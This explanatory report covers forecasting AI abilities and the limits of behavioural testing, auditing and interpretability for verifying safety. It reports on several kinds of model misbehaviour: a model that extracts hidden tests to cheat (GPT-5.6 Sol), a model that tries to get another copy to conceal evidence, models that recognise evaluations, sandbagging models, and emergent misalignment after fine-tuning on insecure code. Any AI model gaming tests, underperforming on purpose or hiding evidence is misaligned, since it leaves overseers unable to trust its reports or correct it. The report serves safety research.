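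The study is a single-author preprint on small models, and Howe limits it to named abilities with known precursors inside the network. Nobody has identified such a precursor for the ability to find new flaws in operating systems. The forecast also comes partway through training, so a developer could use it to decide when to pause a run, but not whether to start one.

### Emergent misalignment

A model's tendencies, like its abilities, can change unexpectedly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

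The broader misalignment did not appear in a comparison where the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant harming its users without telling them. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

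GPT-4o could already write hostile sentences, so forecasting its abilities would not have revealed the problem. "Emergent" here describes a change that followed from a narrow round of extra training, not a jump at a certain model size. A company that fine-tuned the coding agent on its own old, flawed software might cause something similar by accident. Developers should therefore repeat their tests of what a model tends to do after every round of training, even rounds that seem too narrow to matter.

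### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure of general progress in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is another name for cross-entropy loss, which he measures on data held back from training:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ ln p, where N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the log-perplexity is about 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

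OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column below shows them as the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
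|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above about 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki argues that developers create most of a model's intelligence in pretraining, when it learns to predict a large body of text, and then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring it out. On this view, log-perplexity tracks latent ability even when researchers have no good test for it. OpenAI had posed open mathematics problems to its models for more than a year before the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar leap in pretraining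 research is conceivable as early as 2027.

The mathematics results support the idea that abilities can arrive suddenly, but the choice of metric could also explain the jump. A proof either works or fails, so the count of solved problems could have stayed near zero while the models' partial attempts improved. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that many things improve over time, so the correlation with log-perplexity does not show that better text prediction caused the jump in mathematics.

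Pachocki himself gives four caveats about log-perplexity. Developers use different data, so it is difficult to compare companies. Log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also does not reflect advances made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its log-perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, because part of any text is unpredictable.

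How much an improvement matters depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the floor is 0.3, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes about 13% of the error a model could still eliminate. If it is 0.6, the same fall removes about 38%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in log-perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. A developer who projected past progress in a straight line could therefore badly underestimate the next model.

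Comparing models' log-perplexity is difficult even on identical text, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead removes the tokenizer's effect, which is why Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested reporting bits per byte. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the evaluation set. IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to OpenAI's model.

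OpenAI's own series may have a similar problem. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a little held-out data.

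A larger problem for forecasting is that log-perplexity misses some gains in capability. According to Mowshowitz, it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to further training and the move to reasoning models.

A perplexity score also doesn't show what a model will do with its abilities. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that it can't show how an agent will behave when someone gives it an API key, a credential that lets a program use an online service. He would rather test whether models complete tasks and respect the limits of their permissions in isolated environments. Those tests address the coding agent's requirement directly, but unlike perplexity, they require developers to choose the tasks beforehand. Google DeepMind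 researchers also point out that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

At best, Pachocki's figures predict that new capabilities will emerge, but not which ones. He writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which capabilities would appear at which values. He says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be in the range from 0.68 to 0.7, and that "we may not be testing for them today". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted where on the graph any particular capability would appear. This kind of forecast can justify general precautions, such as a larger red team, tighter isolation or a common limit on development, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to protect biological data or password resets.

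### Forecasts that could be proved wrong

Preregistered forecasts would test how well developers can predict a model's abilities before training it. Before training a frontier model, the developer would give an outside body a list of tasks, a probability that the finished model can do each one, and the scoring rules. The list should include tasks that no existing model can do, and some that the developer expects the new model to fail. The outside body would then run the tests, trying hard enough to elicit each ability that a failure would be good evidence the model lacks it.

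The Brier score could also measure the accuracy of these forecasts, using the developer's probabilities instead of the model's. A useful method would have to outperform simple alternatives over several generations of models. One such alternative is to assume that the new model can do whatever the last one could. Howe's experiments show that researchers can work this way with small models, for which dozens of training runs are affordable. Collecting as many results from frontier models would take years. Developers could learn faster by also forecasting the abilities of the medium-sized models they train along the way.

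The outside body should also record unlisted abilities that people discover later. Accurate forecasts for a hundred listed tasks would support setting requirements for those tasks in advance. But if users kept finding serious abilities that nobody had listed, the developer would still need limits that cover any ability the model turns out to have.

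## How much testing from the outside can establish

An outside body that scores a developer's forecasts has to test the finished model, and most safety requirements also depend on such tests. Even perfectly run tests provide limited evidence, because people will use the model far more often than anyone can test it.

Suppose testers give the coding agent n tasks and it stays within its permissions every time. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest rate they can't rule out:

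p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the agent may still fail in 3 tasks out of 10,000, which is 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

An agent that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in two million tasks, it has only about a 22% chance of completing three million tasks without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the requirement allows.

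Running the trials is easier than judging them. A thousand copies of the agent, each spending an hour per task, would finish three million tasks in about four months. Deciding whether each run broke the rule would take a person about 125 working years at five minutes per run. AI judges are faster, but a judge that wrongly flags one permitted run in 1,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that AI judges may also overlook harmful information and favour models from their own developer, according to Business Standard.

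### Results from ordinary software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

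They also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

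*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing and fixing continue. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and harder to find. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust it. This is a bigger problem for language models, because retraining to correct one failure also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so strictly speaking the earlier tests were of a different model.

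Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much other evidence an engineer would need. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds of a million hours without failure, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. A good track record helps less than one might hope. If all n of a company's earlier products met a requirement, and an observer starts with no opinion about the company, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is

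(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes this is about 92%, and even that assumes the new product is similar to the old ones.

They did not dismiss such strict requirements as meaningless. Asking for a rate of one failure per billion hours is reasonable because even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

A developer can make the target easier to verify by limiting how often the system faces the dangerous situation. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Suppose the coding agent's operators let it take only 100 irreversible steps a year. A failure rate of one in 10,000 steps would then mean one failure a century on average, and testers could establish that rate with 30,000 trials without a failure.

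### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/n bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that engineers don't know how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

Suppose the agent comes across another team's password in one task out of 1,000. A representative set of 10,000 tests contains about ten such tasks, and even if the agent passes all ten, its failure rate on them could be as high as 26%. If a new customer stores passwords carelessly, so that the agent finds one in every 50 tasks, it could fail in about 0.5% of all its tasks. That is 17 times the 0.03% bound the testers calculated, even though they made no mistake. Behaviour tied to a rare trigger can survive both testing and safety training.

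Many safety tests are also poorly designed. According to Business Standard, Anthropic criticised tests that consist of a single prompt, because a model may refuse a request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so the tester has to judge the whole conversation. A model may also do well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

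### Models that recognise tests

Tests that closely copy real tasks can still give unrepresentative results if the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in twelve models. The models read 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered several questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

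Each model's result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

The exact figures depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, underestimated the ability by up to 0.08. Which model had written a transcript also accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on real transcripts. All the models tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models.

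These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on this. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which the model said it suspected a test rose from 20% to 80% over training. OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the test itself during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. The real shares may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

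A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. When researchers altered the internal signals of evaluation awareness in several models, safety-relevant behaviour changed too. A model may behave better because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

The more worrying case is a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose it recognises a share a of the tests, mistakes a share b of real tasks for tests, and fails at some fixed rate on everything else. After n clean tests, its failure rate in real use could be as high as

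(3/n) × (1 − b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the bound is eight times the simple one, so after 10,000 tests without a failure it would be 24 failures in 10,000 tasks instead of 3. A model that classified transcripts this well would have an AUROC of at least 0.85, which is within the range that Li and colleagues found. If the model recognises every test, a is 1 and no number of tests can provide a bound.

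### Failures with a common cause

Testers often produce many tests by rewording a few scenarios. If 10,000 tests come from 100 scenarios, and the agent treats every version of a scenario alike, the testers have only 100 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent results would give.

Common causes also affect when failures happen after release. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a misleading instruction on a popular web page could cause thousands of them to make the same mistake within hours. If the agent performs a million tasks a day and fails on average once in a million, it might fail once a day, or not at all for almost three years and then 1,000 times in an afternoon. The average rate is the same in both cases, but a safety team that can handle one failure a day might be unable to handle 1,000 at once.

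Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Running the versions together improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every version. To measure how much the failures of a particular set of versions overlap, an engineer has to observe rare joint failures, which again takes too many tests. Measuring the overlap between the failures of a language model and those of its AI monitor poses the same problem.

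### Why failing a test doesn't show inability

Tests of ability give a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model completes a task in a test, it can do that task, but if it fails, the test shows only that it didn't do it with that prompt, those tools and that amount of effort.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) distinguishes what a system can do in its present circumstances from what it could do after obtaining more resources for itself. In the paper's example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers but could do so if it had a web browser and found an online calculator. Similarly, a model with no apparent hacking ability may gain some if a user's prompt includes the manual for an attack tool.

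Fine-tuning can also reveal harmful abilities that developers have trained a model not to show. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples brought such abilities back. A model may also deliberately underperform. All this weakens any argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm, especially if outsiders can download the weights and train them further.

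Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer wants to give a system new tools, wider distribution or other means of affecting the world. The rule makes sense for the coding agent, since connecting it to the company's email could give it abilities that no earlier test would have detected. But it doesn't cover changes that nobody reports to the auditor, such as a clever prompt that users share.

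### Three measurements of one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

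METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's result depends on how it counts such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
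|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, but METR did not observe whether it could. Counting it as success credits Sol for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR's range was 75 to 350 minutes, with the upper end less than five times the lower.

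METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It still used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is plausible, but it came mainly from evidence other than METR's own measurement. Running the same tasks again would not have resolved the uncertainty, which was about what the results meant. METR also suspects that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so a tester could change the estimate unintentionally.

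### Whether auditors need more than queries

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The 3/n bound, for example, requires independent and representative tests, and an auditor who sees only outputs can do little to check whether the model treated them as tests. Auditors also have to choose inputs based on their own ideas about what might go wrong.

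An auditor with black-box access also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the coding agent never reaches a forbidden server, the model may never have tried to call it, or a gateway may have blocked the calls. A customer who runs the same model without the gateway needs to know which happened.

White-box access also makes attacks more effective. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would most increase the chance of a harmful output, whereas an auditor without them has to try changes and see what happens. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, to which they had full access. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the best attacks on language models are prompts written by people, which require no special access.

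Auditors can also use documents and training data to decide where to look. Fine-tuning a large model often requires settings that take weeks or months to find, so an auditor who has to find them from scratch may use the wrong ones and mistakenly conclude that the model lacks an ability.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum. It points out that black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice and are less likely to leak a company's secrets. The two positions are compatible, since neither treats black-box tests as useless or always sufficient.

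Casper and colleagues think developers can manage the risk of leaks. An auditor could run programs on the weights through a remote interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under strict contracts.

Some audits have since moved in this direction. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which helps separate the model's behaviour from that of its filters. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public summary. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

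Wider access helps auditors find failures and check their assumptions. It doesn't change what a given number of tests without a failure can show statistically, so an auditor who finds no faults still has to explain why the tests would probably have revealed a serious one. Evidence from the model's internals might supply part of that explanation.

### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can get more information from each test than a simple pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that a given query produces a harmful output, even if the output is so unlikely that no ordinary test would show it. They found that the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n roughly

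−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts:

| Query | Probability of a harmful output |
|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

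A tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no harmful output. But according to the forecast, a deployment with 100,000 different questions will probably include one that produces it about once in 60 attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by about five percentage points on average, though this test measured the choice of an answer, which is quite different from taking an action.

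This improves on counting failures, but it has only been tested on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. The forecasts also assume that the test and the deployment draw on the same kinds of query, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their questions to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The method would miss a failure whose cause is absent from the test set, and testers have to name a harmful behaviour before they can measure its probability.

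The method also works best with more than black-box access. The researchers usually calculated the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the model's token probabilities, but an auditor who sees only the text has to sample the same query repeatedly. For the coding agent, each sample might take an hour of work in a simulated company.

### Realistic tests, staged release and monitoring

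Testers can make their tests more representative by building them from real use. A developer could take records of coding sessions, with the users' permission, and have a new agent repeat the work on copies of the systems involved. The developer could also have another model play the user, as Anthropic recommends, so that the user's messages respond to what the tested model says.

Developers can use Li and colleagues' method to check how realistic such tests are by measuring how easily models distinguish them from real sessions. Realism is hard to achieve, though. One proposed technique removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write it again. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected the scores, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Developers should report these scores alongside the safety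 results, because good results on tests that a model easily recognises are weak evidence of safety.

A staged release avoids the problem of imitation by using real tasks, starting with a small group of users. Littlewood and Strigini's work shows how cautiously the developer has to expand access. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of t further uses without a failure, after t₀ clean ones, is

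t₀/(t₀ + t)

A developer that has seen a million uses without a failure has only a 10% chance of getting through another nine million without one. Evidence from other sources can justify larger increases in use. Early users may be more careful than later ones, and may not include the attackers who arrive once a product is popular.

After release, an agent that performs a million tasks a day reaches three million in three days, so monitoring can establish failure rates that would take months to establish in advance. A monitor that misses a random 5% of violations hardly affects the bound on the failure rate. But if it misses one kind of violation every time, even a billion tasks with no detected violations provide no evidence about that kind. A good way to look for such blind spots is to test monitors against agents' attempts to evade or disable them, which OpenAI has done, according to Business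 Standard.

Staged release and monitoring work by letting failures happen while they are still few. This is acceptable when the harm is a broken website that engineers can restore from a backup, but not when one failure could be catastrophic, which is also when testers need the lowest failure rates.

A safety record that improves over time can also be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, particularly because in some of OpenAI's incidents Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Fewer alarms could mean that the model behaves better or that the monitor catches less, and METR says that telling the two apart requires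 deep access to the developer's internal systems.

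## Whether evidence from inside a model is strong enough to rely on

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its activations might still show this. Developers can look for signs of it with probes, sparse autoencoders and models that describe activations in words. Before they use the results in a safety case, they need to know how much a given result should change a reviewer's mind.

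### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Whether evidence from inside a model is strong enough to rely on depends on the detection rate and false-alarm rate of the method that produced it. The detection rate is the share of flawed models that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags. Both rates have to hold for the model under review, which is usually newer and larger than the models researchers used to tune the method.

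Suppose reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the coding agent has a hidden flaw, such as using other teams' passwords whenever nothing suggests it is being tested. Their method detects 90% of such flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of sound models. Out of 10,000 agents like this one, 100 would have the flaw and 9,900 wouldn't. The method would raise an alarm on 90 of the flawed agents and 495 of the sound ones.

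P(flaw, given an alarm) = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

P(flaw, given no alarm) = 10 / (10 + 9,405) ≈ 0.1%

An alarm is therefore wrong about 85% of the time, so it justifies an investigation but hardly justifies cancelling a product. A clean result lowers the estimated risk almost tenfold.

The value of a clean result depends mostly on the detection rate. If the method finds only half of all flaws, a clean result leaves the probability of a flaw at about 0.5%, and if it finds only a fifth, the probability stays above 0.8%. The value of an alarm depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If that rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, an alarm would raise the probability of a flaw to about 65%.

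Measuring a method's detection and false-alarm rates takes many models. To show with 95% confidence that a method detects at least 90% of flaws, researchers would have to test it on 29 flawed models and detect the flaw in every one. To show with the same confidence that it raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of sound models, they would have to test it on 59 sound models and get no false alarms. Each model counts as one trial, however many prompts the auditors give it.

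### Why both rates come from planted flaws

Researchers can only score a method for finding flaws on models whose flaws they already know. If the method misses a flaw in an ordinary model, researchers won't know unless they find the flaw some other way. If it flags a flaw that no behavioural test confirms, the flaw may not exist, or the tests may have missed it. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it.

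Nobody knows how well detection rates for planted flaws carry over to flaws that arise by themselves. Planted flaws may be easier to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a flaw that develops over a whole training run may be more spread out. Planted flaws may also be harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model trained directly to misbehave doesn't have to plan its misbehaviour in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it.

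Deception is especially difficult to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. The paper argues that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

Some apparent examples of deception may be reflexes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like a dog that has learned to whine without intending to mislead.

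Other apparent lies may be fiction. One test prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. The model assured the President that the documents were secure, which contradicted the prompt, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to stop claiming this. They think this was closer to an honest mistake than a lie.

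A probe that scores well on such examples may have learned to detect reflexes or fiction rather than deception. Researchers could avoid the ambiguity by using only cases where the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive, but a monitor could catch those cases by reading the text.

### Blind auditing games

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. They then had four teams who didn't know the objective investigate the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. This shows that auditors can find a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it. But there was only one such objective, so the result is better evidence about the teams than about how many different flaws their methods would catch. The exercise also included no sound models made to look suspicious,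 so it couldn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective that wasn't there.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had a blue team of three or four people try to work out which of five models were sandbagging, meaning scoring below their real ability. A red team had fine-tuned all five. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the red team had added to cause false alarms.

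In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

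Most of the first-phase errors came from relying too much on transcripts and prompts. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team found the results hard to interpret and calibrate, so it didn't know when to trust them.

Five models are far too few to estimate either rate, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer statistical guarantees. The red team also designed the decoys to fool the auditors, which ordinary training doesn't do. Still, real models have plenty of odd behaviors, so a probe that reacts to double negatives would probably cause problems in practice.

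The most useful result for developers was that all the sandbagging models returned to full performance when Taylor and colleagues trained them on one correct answer from the test. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the improvement didn't show which models had been. But if training brings out a model's abilities, a developer who wants to know what the model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding them. Taylor and colleagues caution that full performance may be harder to restore in models that sandbag without being trained to than in password-locked models.

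### An automated audit of 56 models

Auditing games with people are slow, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, faking solutions to impossible coding problems or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways.

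The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts for the target model. The most successful of these, which had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the target's internals.

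On the easiest models, five tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model, though they did help in individual cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but it succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words and in 15 with a tool that needed no internal access.

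Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. On a model that faked coding solutions, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another internal tool pushed the models' activations toward honesty, but the models then confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A more capable agent, or an experienced person, might make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Their results are therefore better evidence about what automated audits could do in early 2026 than about what the activations contain.

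All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives detection rates but no false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, a clean result from the best tool would lower a 1% risk of such behaviour to about 0.4%. On the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean result would lower the risk only to about 0.8%.

### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

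In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test requests included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

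An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new requests. Detectors that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the new requests. The team had expected them to do better, because it thought a detector with only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns. Probes also did worse when the researchers gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost relevant information.

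The team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere, though it found them useful for checking data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could check data this way about as well.

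This result counts against sparse autoencoders but supports the use of internal evidence in general. A probe that takes little compute worked on jailbreaks that were not in its training data, so developers can use one today to screen requests. However, the test used new requests to the same model, so it doesn't show that the method would work equally well on a new model.

People can also tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, so the researchers had reliable labels for training the probe. Researchers have no comparable labels for whether a coding agent secretly intends to exceed its permissions. Sparse autoencoders were attractive largely because they need no labels and might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. The comparison with probes on a known concept doesn't test whether sparse autoencoders can do this.

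### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many small regions of the brain that some matched by chance.

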